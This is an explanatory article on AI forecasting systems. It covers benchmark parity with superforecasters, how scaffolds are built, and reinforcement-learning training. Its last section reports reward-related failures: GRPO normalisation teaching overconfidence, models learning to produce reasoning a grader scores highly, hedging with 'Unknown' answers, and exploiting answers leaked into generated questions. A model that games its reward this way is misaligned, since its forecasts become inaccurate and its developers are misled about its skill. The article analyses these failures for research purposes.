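Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds report in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that superforecasters led the best AI systems on ForecastBench by 0.017 on the Brier scale in January 2026. Six months later, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several systems had "likely reached parity". For each system, it tested the hypothesis that the system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for the leading system, from the start-up Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

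A p-value of 0.14 means that if the Google system were as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in seven. That is too often to conclude that the system is worse, but it is little evidence that the two are equally accurate. Cassi's result is more favourable. The institute says the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

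AI systems caught up first on dataset questions, in May. By July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, which covers only these questions. Three entries from a company called Torchcast were at the top. The institute accepts that language models may have an advantage on dataset questions.

It therefore gave more weight to market questions, where Cassi's system had become the first named AI entry to rank above the superforecasters. Dominus dates the change to 29 June and puts the scores on 11 August at 76.6 for Cassi and 75.6 for the superforecasters. A lead this small could easily be due to chance. On the Brier scale, Cassi's margin over the market price was only 0.005 larger than the superforecasters'. Combining the uncertainty in the two margins gives an interval for that difference from 0.029 in Cassi's favour to 0.020 in the superforecasters' favour,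 which still includes a human lead as large as January's overall gap.

More AI forecasts can't fix this, because the human score, which is based on 57 resolved market questions, is itself uncertain by about 0.017 either way. Even if Cassi answered an unlimited number of questions, the comparison couldn't detect a human lead or deficit smaller than that. Only new human forecasts would reduce that uncertainty. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but the results do not yet appear to be public.

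A reader of an earlier update from Bastani and colleagues objected that ForecastBench put AI models at a disadvantage. It compared single models with the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, and a group's median usually beats its typical member. The leading entries have since largely removed this disadvantage by combining several forecasts of their own.

### Good Judgment's objections

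Good Judgment, which disputes the claim of parity, sells superforecasters' work to governments, companies and charities. Cassi, xAI and Google sell AI. Metaculus has an interest on both sides because it hires out its Pros and runs the bot tournaments. The institute sells neither human nor AI forecasts, though a headline about parity draws attention to its benchmark.

Good Judgment's main complaint is that ForecastBench compares new AI systems with old human forecasts. Thirty-nine superforecasters answered the questions once, on 21 July 2024. They worked largely alone, on many questions and under time pressure. The company estimates in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that about eight people forecast each question. Even its basic client jobs use at least 16 people, who work as a team and update their forecasts as news arrives.

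The benchmark measures how far each forecaster beat the market price on the same question, so the age of the forecasts matters less than it seems. Dominus checked whether the superforecasters had received an unusually favourable mix of questions, and correcting for the mix changed their margin over the market only from 0.0173 to 0.0179. The comparison still depends on market prices having been as hard to beat in 2024 as in 2026. If markets have become more accurate since then, the AI systems face the harder task.

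The point about teamwork is fair, and it limits the parity claim to superforecasters who forecast once and mostly alone. But Metaculus's Pros can confer, and they make new forecasts every season. In its July reply to the institute, Good Judgment praised Metaculus for keeping its human benchmark fresh and noted that the Pros had led every time "by a large margin", which was true of the results then available. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), published on 2 September, reports that the margin fell to about one point in the spring. Good Judgment also says that language models haven't matched superforecasters in its own client work, but it gives no figures and admits that the sample is small.

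Its second complaint is that some market questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, are really dataset questions. A sports database can settle this afterwards, but a forecaster still has to think about injuries, opponents and how long each team will last. The long statistical record does make the question easier for a machine than one about a new government's first crisis. The complaint therefore weakens the institute's description of market questions as tests of judgment about novel events. It doesn't show that people would beat machines on the novel questions, which would have to be scored separately to find out.

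Dataset questions have a related problem because developers now know the templates and data sources and can build tools for them, whereas the superforecasters first saw them in 2024. A system prepared this way may really be better at forecasting those series without being better at anything else.

Good Judgment also points to early AI leads that disappeared. In March 2026 four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, but by 13 April, as more questions resolved, only one did. One would expect this when many systems enter and a few start with good luck. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a surveyed forecaster who argues that, with enough attempts, some system will eventually pass the human mark by chance. The institute replies that early rankings are fairly stable, and 17 entries above the mark are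 harder to attribute to luck than four. Cassi's lead on market questions lasted at least six weeks, though its June and August scores must share many of the same resolved questions.

The company's last argument concerns entrants that copy the market price they receive. It cites a Financial Times backtest on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024, in which an AI system matched the market but did not beat it. The system's explanations showed that it had relied heavily on market prices. According to Good Judgment, its superforecasters did beat the market. In September 2025 they kept their forecast of a rate cut at 100% while the market was in the low 90s. The AI dipped below 90% before rising again.

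This is useful evidence about one system, but the Fed makes only about eight scheduled decisions a year. One correct forecast made at 100% also proves little. If the market is well calibrated, anyone who rounds its 92% forecasts up to 100% will be right 92% of the time, and will look more perceptive than the market whenever they are right.

### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is open to both people and AI systems. Mantic's system came eighth in summer 2025, a surprisingly good result for AI at the time. In spring 2026 Preseen came third, behind two people. On 5 September AI systems took first, second and fifth places, and people took third and fourth. The Hindustan Times reports that the questions in that round included the price of Brent crude and whether a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship would spread to at least five people who had not been passengers.

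A season has only about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten, so luck plays a large part in who wins. In Metaculus's spring comparison of individuals, first and tenth place were only 5 points apart, while a forecaster's average over 99 questions typically had a margin of error of 6 or 7 points. With the same scatter, the margin over fifty questions would be about 9 points. The Cup's margins will differ somewhat because it scores forecasts over the whole time a question is open, but the order of the top few forecasters is clearly not a reliable guide to their relative skill.

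The human field is also weaker than its size suggests. About 1,130 people entered in spring 2026, but only 54 of them forecast more than three quarters of the questions. Entrants gain points by forecasting early and updating often, which takes a volunteer many evenings but is easy for a bot. Part of the bots' success may therefore come from persistence rather than better judgment on the same evidence, though persistence is still valuable to a user who wants up-to-date forecasts.

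Several unrelated systems have reached the top places in successive rounds, so luck doesn't easily explain the whole pattern. The newsletter Telling the Future argued in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. Its author, who now works with Preseen, has changed his mind. He thinks subjective judgment matters less than he had believed, because people often use it in place of research they don't have time to do. For one Cup question, for example, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board. But he describes tournament results as closer to exhibition matches than to strict tests.

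Start-ups also cite their trading profits. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, and FutureSearch gained 6% on $100,000 between June and September. The Kalshi gain required almost sixteen doublings, so a few lucky bets would not have been enough. But reporters tend to write about the most successful traders, and a trader only has to be better or faster than whoever takes the other side of the bet, who may not be a top forecaster. FutureSearch still employs a human superforecaster, though its chief executive told The Straits Times (*Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*) that AI would overtake that forecaster.

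### Who predicted this?

When Bastani and colleagues updated ForecastBench in October 2025, they cited a podcast in which the statistician Nate Silver expected machines to need 10 to 15 years to match superforecasters. The economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two years, which was much closer.

Bastani and colleagues made a more precise prediction in January 2026 by extending a trend. The best system's Brier score had improved by 0.015 in a year, and the remaining gap was 0.017, so at that rate parity would come a little over a year after the latest result, from October 2025.

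| Prediction | Expected date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Parity on dataset questions (Bastani and colleagues) | June 2026 | May 2026 |
| Parity on market questions (Bastani and colleagues) | August 2026 | AI narrowly ahead from late June 2026 |
| Overall parity (Bastani and colleagues) | November 2026 (95% interval January 2026 to November 2027) | "Likely", July 2026 |
| Standard bots pass the Metaculus community (Metaculus) | April 2026 | Close, but not there in May 2026 |
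| Standard bots pass the Pros (Metaculus) | Mid-2027 | Open |
| AI beats superforecasters on ForecastBench (survey reported by Good Judgment) | 2028 (superforecasters), 2030 (experts), 2033 (public) | Open |

The simple trend did well, though if anything it was too slow. That judgement partly depends on accepting the institute's announcement of parity, which relies on the same uncertain human score. Metaculus's dates are for bots that run one model with a standard prompt, so the strong results of specialised systems in 2026 don't show whether those dates are right.

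The Forecasting Research Institute's survey, published in February, asked when AI would beat the superforecasters' score, which is harder than matching it. The superforecasters expected this sooner than the experts or the public did, but many of them said it wouldn't mean much, because the benchmark's questions favour machines. If a system takes a clear lead before 2028, all three groups will have predicted too late a date, as forecasters of AI progress often have.

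### Will AI pull ahead on geopolitics?

Parity is also compatible with a well-known sceptical prediction. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams and use simple software. They argue that such events depend heavily on chance, and that skilled people are already close to the limit of what can be predicted.

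Nothing so far contradicts them. The combined spring and summer results from Metaculus are consistent with a bot lead of at most about 2 points, which is equivalent to giving 61% to an outcome that the Pros gave 60%. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that AI forecasters "equal or beat" the best people on traditional questions, citing ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup. "Equal" is reasonable, but the evidence for "beat" is only the Cup, which had fifty questions, and a lead on ForecastBench too small to distinguish from luck.

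These tests mix geopolitics with business, sport, science and other topics, and their main results don't score it separately. If 20 of the 99 spring questions were geopolitical, a separate score would have a margin of error of about 8 points, too wide to be much use. The bots could have a large advantage in geopolitics that the overall score doesn't show, but that would be odd. To lead by 10 points on those 20 questions and still score −1.25 overall, they would have to trail by about 4 points on everything else, and both sides of the dispute expect machines to do best where data is plentiful.

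The claim about a limit is harder to check. If people are near the limit, the bots' scores should level off around zero. The rise from −1.25 to −0.26 fits that, but it also fits a steady climb that will continue past zero.

Averaging the bots' and the Pros' forecasts would have scored about as well as the Pros alone. Under the log score, the average of two forecasts always scores at least as well as the midpoint of their separate scores, and the more the forecasts differ, the larger the gain. Given the scatter in the spring results, the gain over that midpoint would have been roughly 0.4 points. A better way of combining the forecasts might score higher, but the bots' forecasts don't seem to have contained much information that the Pros had missed. That fits the idea of a limit, though both teams may have been reading the same news.

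Top human forecasters already use AI for research, and a forecaster at Mantic told the Hindustan Times that he treats his company's system as another professional he can consult. He also thinks people keep an advantage on questions that take years to resolve, but nobody has tested this properly because good AI forecasters are too new. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about human teams with only simple tools, so comparing AI with Pros who rely on a strong AI forecaster would no longer test it fairly.

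Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) provides a more direct comparison on politics. The group, which surveys political scientists about American democracy, has published forecasts from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch alongside those of its experts and the Metaculus community. The experts' forecasts cover only six events, so even if one side did better on all six, that would be weak evidence about a difference of a few points.

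## What does a forecasting system add around the language model?

A language model will give a probability when asked, but the answer may be poor. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested 14 models without access to news. Most had Brier scores around 0.25 or worse, no better than always saying 50%, and the best, a version of GPT-4, scored 0.208. The team then built a scaffold that searched for news, summarised it and averaged several forecasts. Together with some extra training, this improved the score to 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the crowds on the websites where the questions were posted. Most later systems follow the same outline.

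A question from a 2025 Metaculus tournament shows what the steps do. Forecasters had to predict whether the reference website WorldAtlas.com would display the name "Gulf of America" before 1 July 2025. President Trump had ordered the change from "Gulf of Mexico" that January, but the answer turned out to be no. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes how its system, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, researched the question.

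### Reading the rules and searching

The system first has to work out what would count as a "yes". An article on the site could use the new name while the maps kept the old one, so the detailed rules matter. No experiment tests this step on its own, but bot makers report serious mistakes. One told Metaculus that they took a few days to realise their bot should open the links in the questions. Another developer's bot lost 80 points on one question by confusing the units, according to Metaculus. Several bots have treated open questions as already settled and given near-certain answers.

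The next step is to split the question into sub-questions. Halawi and colleagues found that a model asked directly for search queries missed relevant considerations. For an election, it looked for polls, but when they told it to write sub-questions first, it also looked into campaign finances and the economy. For WorldAtlas, useful sub-questions would be whether other map publishers had adopted the name and how often the site redraws its maps.

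Halawi and colleagues' system chose its search queries before reading anything. In *agentic* search, the model reads each result before deciding what to look for next. In one run, Murphy's system began with a general search about the gulf, opened a page on the site, and eventually searched for how the site produces its maps, a query that would have been hard to think of at the start.

Bridgewater's *AIA Forecaster* report compares the two methods in a backtest on ForecastBench questions. Without search, the system scored 0.1230. With the better of two search providers, it scored 0.1174 using fixed queries and 0.1140 using agentic search. Search made a far larger difference in a live test on 64 markets in August 2025, where the system scored 0.1002 with it and 0.3609 without it. Outdated knowledge probably explains the larger gap, since the backtest questions came from July 2024, soon after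 the training data of leading models such as OpenAI's o3 ended, and the live questions came more than a year later.

In Bridgewater's backtest, one provider did better with both methods. But Metaculus compared providers over three seasons and found that none was consistently best, so developers probably gain little from looking for the best one. Using several may work better. Among 39 bot makers who answered Metaculus's autumn 2025 survey, the number of research sources had a correlation of 0.42 with tournament score. Prize winners used an average of 1.75 sources, and the others used 1.00. This doesn't prove that a second source helps, since developers who add one may also be more careful in other ways.

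### From a base rate to a forecast

A *base rate* is how often similar events have happened. It should keep a forecaster from overreacting to the latest news, but it depends on which events count as similar. In the WorldAtlas run, the system first put the chance at 5% because attempts to rename places usually fail. It raised that to 65% after it found that Google Maps had adopted the new name. The 5% estimate was based on attempted renamings in general, while the 65% estimate was based on seeing the case as a mapmaker responding to a presidential order. The bot that won Metaculus's tournament in the second quarter of 2025 handled this by writing two reports, one on historical rates and one on the particular situation.

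Where data are plentiful, a forecaster can do fairly well with base rates alone. An earlier version of Murphy's paper, *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), lists how often each type of ForecastBench dataset question resolves "yes". Questions about tenfold jumps in conflict, for example, almost never do. A program that submitted these rates as its forecasts had a Brier Index of 58.3 on dataset questions, compared with 62.7 for Murphy's full system. Giving the full system these rates made almost no difference, because it could already look up better data.

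A forecasting system sometimes does better without the language model. Murphy's system used a simple statistical method for one database of economic statistics because the model interpreted the raw numbers poorly. *When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?* (2026) treats this as a general problem of deciding when a system should search, reason, adopt an outside estimate or rely on historical data.

Bayes' rule is the textbook way to move from a base rate to a forecast. For each piece of evidence, the forecaster multiplies the odds by how many times more likely that evidence would be if the answer were "yes" than if it were "no". Suppose the starting chance is 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, and the presidential order is ten times as likely if WorldAtlas will change its maps as if it won't. The odds become 10 to 19, a chance of 34%. If the forecaster then counts Google's new label as another tenfold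 piece of evidence, the chance rises to 84%. But Google was responding to the same order, so this counts much of the evidence twice.

Murphy tested explicit Bayesian updating. A model rated from 0 to 10 how typical each set of search results would be if the answer were "yes" and if it were "no", and a formula used the ratings to update the odds. On 80 questions with identical evidence, the best version scored 65.7 on the Brier Index, where higher is better, against 70.4 when the model judged the evidence informally. The best version gave each piece of evidence only about a third of its calculated weight, which suggests that double counting was a problem. Prompts built around Bayesian updating also did worse than others in two rounds of prompt testing by Metaculus, though the samples were small. The problem seems to be the numbers the models supply, since Bayes' rule itself is sound.

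### Averaging several runs

Murphy's system researched the WorldAtlas question five times. Each run started at 50% and found different pages, and the final forecasts averaged 57%. The lowest, 28%, came from the only run to conclude that the site used fixed map images that might take years to update.

Averaging reduces the damage from such differences. For any set of forecasts of one event,

average Brier score of the forecasts = Brier score of their average + their variance.

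The five forecasts had a standard deviation of 0.20, so their variance was about 0.04. The average forecast scored 0.325, while a typical run scored about 0.365. The average beats a typical run whichever way the question resolves, but it can still be worse than the best run, and here the sceptical run scored 0.078.

In Bridgewater's backtest, averaging ten runs improved the score from 0.1182 to 0.1140. Taking the median worked about as well, and most of the gain came from the first five runs.

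Improving on the plain average is difficult. When Bridgewater used a language model as a supervisor, giving it all ten forecasts and asking for a final answer, the model's answers scored 0.1168, worse than the average, because it gave too much weight to outliers. A different kind of supervisor did better, at 0.1125. It identified the points on which the runs differed, searched for facts to resolve them, and replaced the average only when its confidence was high. On the WorldAtlas question, it might have checked how the site makes its maps. However, Murphy reports, without giving figures, that a method based on Bridgewater's did worse than a plain average in his preliminary tests.

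### Different models and weak models

Repeating a model removes only the errors that vary from run to run. If the model misunderstands how a parliament works, all ten runs may make the same mistake. Suppose each forecast's error has variance *v* and any two errors have a correlation of *r*. The error of the average of *K* forecasts then has variance

*v* × [*r* + (1 − *r*) ÷ *K*].

With five runs of one model and a correlation of 0.8, the variance falls only to 0.84*v*, and more runs cannot reduce it below 0.8*v*. With five different models and a correlation of 0.3, the variance falls to 0.44*v*.

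This may also explain why giving one model several personas has disappointed developers. Asking it to answer as an economist and then as a diplomat changes its approach more than its knowledge. One prize winner told Metaculus that personas had been a mistake, and Metaculus found little or no improvement from them in two small tests.

The practical evidence for mixing models is weaker than the theoretical case. The maker of nostreambot, the top open-source bot in autumn 2025, added xAI's Grok because its errors differed from those of the other models. But in Metaculus's spring 2026 survey, bots that combined different models did no better than the rest. Murphy also found no benefit from combining models with the same architecture.

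Variety doesn't make up for poor accuracy either, which probably explains why the team of all 274 bots did so much worse than the ten best in the summer 2026 tournament. Suppose a good bot's average squared distance from the true probability is 0.01 and a weak bot's is 0.05. Even if their errors are unrelated, averaging their forecasts gives an average squared distance of (0.01 + 0.05) ÷ 4 = 0.015, which is worse than the good bot alone. With equal weights, adding the second bot helps only if its average squared distance is less than three times the first's.

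Metaculus takes the median of the bots' forecasts on yes-or-no questions, which gives no protection when most of the bots are weak. If most of the 274 bots hedge towards 50% or rely on the same outdated information, the median will have the same flaw. On numeric questions, Metaculus takes an average instead, so every weak bot affects the result directly.

### Recalibration

The usual way to recalibrate forecasts is *Platt scaling*, which uses the formula

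logit(*p*′) = *a* × logit(*p*) + *b*,

where logit(*p*) = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), *p* is the original forecast and *p*′ the corrected one. Developers usually choose *a* and *b* to fit past forecasts and their outcomes. With *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 0, a forecast of 0.70 has a logit of 0.85, which becomes 1.27, and the corrected forecast is 0.78. Values of *a* above 1 push forecasts away from 50%, which forecasters call *extremizing*, and values below 1 pull them back. A negative *b* lowers every forecast, which helps if the system says "yes" too often.

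Whether extremizing improves the forecasts depends on how often the events happen. If events given 70% happen 78% of the time, changing 70% to 78% improves the expected Brier score by about 0.0065. If the system was already calibrated, the change worsens the score by the same amount. The two forecasts score equally if the events happen 74% of the time. Extremizing also worsens any forecast on the wrong side of 50%. It would have raised the 57% forecast for WorldAtlas to 60%.

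Bridgewater found that language models hedge, often saying 60% when 85% would be right, and suspects that training based on human ratings causes this. Averaging forecasts can also give too cautious an answer when the forecasters have different information. If two people start from 50% and each reaches 70% from separate, independent evidence, someone with both sets of evidence should say 84%. If they read the same articles, 70% is already right. Extremizing, which means moving the average further from 50%, is therefore easier to justify for a group with varied information than for ten runs of one model on the same news.

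Recalibration with *a* set at √3 (about 1.73) improved Bridgewater's backtest score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, more than the supervisor did. Metaculus found that it would have improved bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions in the first half of 2025. In 2026, however, Murphy found no clear benefit for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and bots in the spring survey that extremized their forecasts tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.30). Newer models may hedge less, in which case a correction fitted to an older model would make them overconfident.

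A single formula can also improve some forecasts and worsen others. A system that is overconfident about elections may be right to put the chance of a tenfold jump in conflict close to 0%, and pulling every forecast towards 50% would make its conflict forecasts worse. Murphy therefore tested a version with a separate *b* for each source of questions.

### Capping extreme forecasts

As a last step, many bots limit how close a forecast can get to 0% or 100%. Murphy's system submits nothing below 2% or above 98%. This reduces the damage from a misread question or an invented fact. Under Metaculus's log score, multiplied by 100, a bot that gives 99.9% to an event that doesn't happen scores −691, while a bot capped at 98% scores −391. When the event does happen, the cap lowers the score by about 2 points. The cap therefore improves the average score if more than about one in 160 of the 99.9% forecasts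 is wrong.

But the system can then no longer make the fine distinctions between very small probabilities that the log score is meant to reward.

### What the bot makers' surveys show

Metaculus's two surveys give different pictures of which methods go with high scores.

| Method | Autumn 2025 | Spring 2026 correlation |
|---|---|---|
| More research sources | Correlation +0.42 | +0.19 |
| More model calls per question | About 28 for winners, 7 for others | +0.20 |
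| Capping forecasts | Correlation +0.48 among winners | −0.03 |
| Calculating base rates | Correlation +0.38 among winners | +0.02 |
| Checking similar questions | 34% of winners, no others | +0.34 |
| Combining several forecasts | 86% of winners | −0.19 |
| Researching sub-questions | – | +0.24 |

The spring correlations cover about 40 bots, so each has a margin of error of roughly 0.3 either way. Metaculus tested 33 features and found none significant after correcting for the number of tests. Without the correction, four would have been significant, compared with the one or two expected by chance. The links with capping and base rates that stood out in autumn had disappeared by spring.

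Neither survey shows what causes a high score. Winners may have made 28 calls per question because extra research and repeated forecasts help, or because people who spend more on their bots also test them more carefully. The negative figure for combining forecasts doesn't refute the arithmetic of averaging, because the bots that didn't combine forecasts may have differed in other ways. Experiments that change one component at a time are better evidence of what helps.

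In spring, the underlying model had the strongest link to a bot's score. Bots that used GPT-5.4 for their final forecast tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.42. Metaculus has long found that the choice of model matters more than the prompt, though it estimates that good scaffolds in autumn 2025 added about as much as nine months of progress in models.

### Two complete systems

The AIA Forecaster combines agentic search, ten runs, the supervisor and recalibration. In its main backtest, it scored 0.108, against 0.111 for the superforecasters who answered the same ForecastBench questions in 2024. It stayed ahead even when Bridgewater recalibrated the superforecasters' forecasts with the value of *a* that gave them their best score, so one of the objections to FiveThirtyNine does not apply to this comparison.

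Leakage is harder to rule out. Bridgewater estimated that 1.65% of search results contained information from after the forecast date. Removing the results its automated checker flagged changed the score by only 0.0002, but the checker missed 9 of the 25 leaks that people found in a sample of 502 results. Any leaks it missed would have remained after this removal, and the lead over the superforecasters was only 0.003.

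The system did less well on a harder set of 1,610 forecasts about heavily traded markets, scoring 0.126 against 0.111 for the market price. A mixture of about one third system and two thirds market scored 0.106, so the system's forecasts contained information that the price did not reflect. Halawi and colleagues found a similar result in 2024, when the average of their system's forecasts and the crowd's scored 0.146, slightly better than the crowd alone. In Bridgewater's live test, the system scored 0.1002 and the market 0.1111, but 64 questions are too few to show that the system was better.

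The Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster mainly adds a *belief state*, a short note that the model rewrites after each search. The note contains the current probability, the evidence on each side and the open questions. It should help because models can lose track of important facts as search results accumulate. In a backtest on 400 ForecastBench questions, the system had an overall Brier Index of 73.3, compared with 70.8 for Cassi's system at the time and 69.9 for a program that used only market prices and base rates.

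Murphy also ran the system with and without the note. The note improved the Brier Index by 3.0 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 2.0 with the smaller Gemini 3 Flash, mostly on market questions. With GPT-5.4, the score fell by 0.4, a difference that chance could explain. The note also made the Gemini models' runs agree more closely, which may partly explain the improvement.

The earlier version of the paper reported a larger improvement from the full scaffold with another model, Kimi K2.5. Murphy later left out his results for that model because, without the note, it had submitted an answer in only 6% of its runs on market questions, and the software recorded a forecast of 50% for each failure. With the note, it submitted an answer in 82% of runs, and the software could use the last probability in the note when a run failed. Much of the apparent gain in judgment may have come from getting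 a forecast from the model more often.

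## How are language models trained to forecast?

Unlike adding a scaffold, training a model on forecasting questions changes the model itself. Since 2025, several groups have reported that this training lets fairly small models forecast as well as much larger ones, though the evidence comes mostly from their own backtests.

### Learning from outcomes

Language models learn to forecast through *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts a task many times, receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat what earned higher rewards. In forecasting, the reward is based on comparing the model's prediction with what happened. AI companies also use reinforcement learning widely for mathematics and programming, where software can check an answer immediately.

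1. Developers collect questions about events that took place after the model's training data ended, so that they know the answers and the model doesn't.
2. They give the model a question, usually with news from before a set date. The model writes out its reasoning and ends with a probability.
3. They repeat this several times for each question. The reasoning varies because the model chooses its words partly at random.
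4. A proper scoring rule turns each probability into a reward. A common choice is the Brier score with a minus sign, so that higher is better.
5. An algorithm compares the rewards and adjusts the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Reasoning that earned an above-average reward becomes more likely, and the rest becomes less likely.

Suppose the question is whether a ceasefire will hold until December, and the model answers it four times.

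| Answer | Reward if it holds | Relative to average | Reward if it fails | Relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.64 | −0.34 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| 40% | −0.36 | −0.06 | −0.16 | +0.14 |
| 60% | −0.16 | +0.14 | −0.36 | −0.06 |
| 80% | −0.04 | +0.26 | −0.64 | −0.34 |

The average reward is −0.30 whether or not the ceasefire holds. If it holds, training reinforces the answers of 60% and 80%, the second almost twice as strongly. The adjustment applies to all the words that led to the number. If the 80% answer relied on reports of troop withdrawals and the 20% answer on an angry speech, the model becomes slightly more likely to rely on troop withdrawals next time. It also becomes more likely to repeat anything irrelevant in the 80% answer.

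Each training update combines many questions. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) made 33 updates, each based on eight answers to each of 64 questions.

### Lucky outcomes

Suppose the ceasefire has a 30% chance of holding. The best answers are then 20% and 40%, but if the ceasefire holds, as it will on three in ten such questions, training reinforces the 80% answer most. Averaged over both outcomes, the 20% and 40% answers each score 0.08 above the average, the 60% answer scores level with it, and the 80% answer scores 0.16 below it, so training reliably favors the better answers only over many questions.

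With 25 independent questions of this kind, answering 80% would still earn a higher total reward than answering 20% about 2% of the time. Finer distinctions require far more data, and training would need about 350 questions to tell with the same reliability that 30% is a better answer than 40%. Comparing answers to the same question helps, because a hard question lowers all the rewards together, but it can't remove the luck in how the question turned out.

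Developers can't always reuse a small set of questions to train a model. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) showed their model each question only once because repeating questions made it memorise the outcomes. But another team went through a larger set five times, and its model still improved on new questions.

Some developers replace the outcome with a less noisy reward. A market price of 30%, for example, would be a better training signal for the ceasefire question than the fact that the ceasefire held. But the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out that this swaps random error for bias, because the model also learns the market's mistakes. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026), another language model grades the reasoning without access to the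 outcome. This removes luck from the reward, but the model learns to produce reasoning that the grader scores highly, which may not make its forecasts accurate.

### Rewards that teach the wrong thing

The usual algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), subtracts the average reward for a question from each reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of that question's rewards. This keeps the updates similar in size, but it can make a forecaster overconfident.

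Suppose an event has a 10% chance and the model answers 2% once and 10% once. If the event doesn't happen, the 2% answer scores higher by 0.0096. If it does happen, the 10% answer scores higher by 0.1504. The 10% answer therefore scores higher on average, because its rare gains outweigh its frequent small losses. After the division, every gain and loss has the same size. The 2% answer still scores higher nine times out of ten, so training pushes the model towards 2%.

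Turtel and colleagues saw this effect when they trained a model with the division: 39.3% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. Without the division, only 7.9% were that extreme. But the model trained without it sometimes mixed Chinese and English or produced gibberish, so they added penalties for nonsense and missing explanations. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that on questions with several possible outcomes, the division can also flatten the forecast or move probability from one outcome to another. In their tests, it worsened the probabilities but hardly changed how often the outcome rated most likely was correct, so a developer who checked only the top outcome would have missed the problem.

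A proper score can also discourage useful guesses. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a model called OpenForecaster on questions that ask for a name as well as a probability, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. With a Brier-type reward alone, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40% of questions. Under that reward, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns only 0.01 on average, barely more than not guessing. Adding a full point for a correct answer raises the average to 0.11, and doing so cut the share of "Unknown" answers to about 4%. Rewarding accuracy alone made the model's stated confidence worse than useless by their measure.

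### Writing questions automatically

Training a model to forecast takes thousands of questions, and people write them slowly. Questions on prediction markets concentrate on American politics, sport and cryptocurrency. Most are yes-or-no questions, so a model that reasons poorly often gets a good reward by chance. Developers therefore use language models to write questions from the news.

To train OpenForecaster, Chandak and colleagues had one model write up to three questions from each of about 248,000 articles. A second model rejected 60% of the 745,000 questions, most often because the article didn't clearly settle the answer. It then chose the best question from each remaining article. Over 40% of the chosen questions contained the answer, despite instructions to avoid this, and the second model rewrote or discarded them. The team also dropped questions with numerical answers and those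 that resolved before 2024, which left 52,183. Producing the training set cost about $2,200.

The checks made a large difference. A model trained on 30,000 unfiltered questions became worse at forecasting, presumably because it had learned to look for the answer in the question. Once the team removed the leaks, training improved forecasting. With all the checks, 10,000 questions produced better results than 30,000 with only the leaks removed.

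This method still uses articles that report the outcome to write questions, so the wording can reveal part of the answer. For example, asking who will become prime minister by 17 July reveals that someone probably will. Lightning Rod Labs, the start-up behind the Foresight models, avoids this by writing each question from an earlier article and having a separate model look for the answer in later ones. The company's *How we built the number 1 AI forecaster* gives the example of a January 2025 article about Capital One's planned purchase of Discover, which becomes a question about whether regulators will approve the deal by the end of March. If no approval appears in later news, the answer is "no".

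Automated systems sometimes resolve forecasting questions incorrectly. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had a system write 1,499 questions and resolve them several months later. They estimate that about 96% of the questions were clear and verifiable and that the system resolved about 95% correctly. Such errors matter most for unlikely events. If 5% of yes answers are recorded as no and 5% of no answers as yes, events with a 1% chance will seem to happen 5.9% of the time, and a model trained on those answers will learn to predict about 6%.

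Question generation can also run continuously. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that collects about 2,000 questions a day from 72 websites and keeps 500 that cover a balanced range of topics. The model forecasts events due the next day, and the system stores the model's reasoning and updates its weights once the answers arrive. Nobody knows the outcomes beforehand, so they can't leak. But a one-day delay suits questions such as tomorrow's highest temperature in Dallas much better than questions about a treaty.

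Ye and colleagues make several forecasting tasks from each event by asking about it on different dates before it resolves. This turned 1,028 events into 3,965 tasks, and it worked better than using one date per event. But tasks about the same event aren't independent, because they share an outcome. If a ceasefire holds by luck, every task about it trains the model on the same misleading result.

### What the experiments found

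Turtel and colleagues trained a model with 14 billion weights on 10,000 Polymarket questions and 100,000 generated ones. They tested it on 1,265 later questions, giving it news headlines. The average of seven runs scored 0.190 (lower is better), compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's much larger o1 and 0.151 for the market price. The generated questions may have contributed little. The best model trained on only the Polymarket questions scored 0.199 in a single run, and averaging seven runs could account for some of the improvement.

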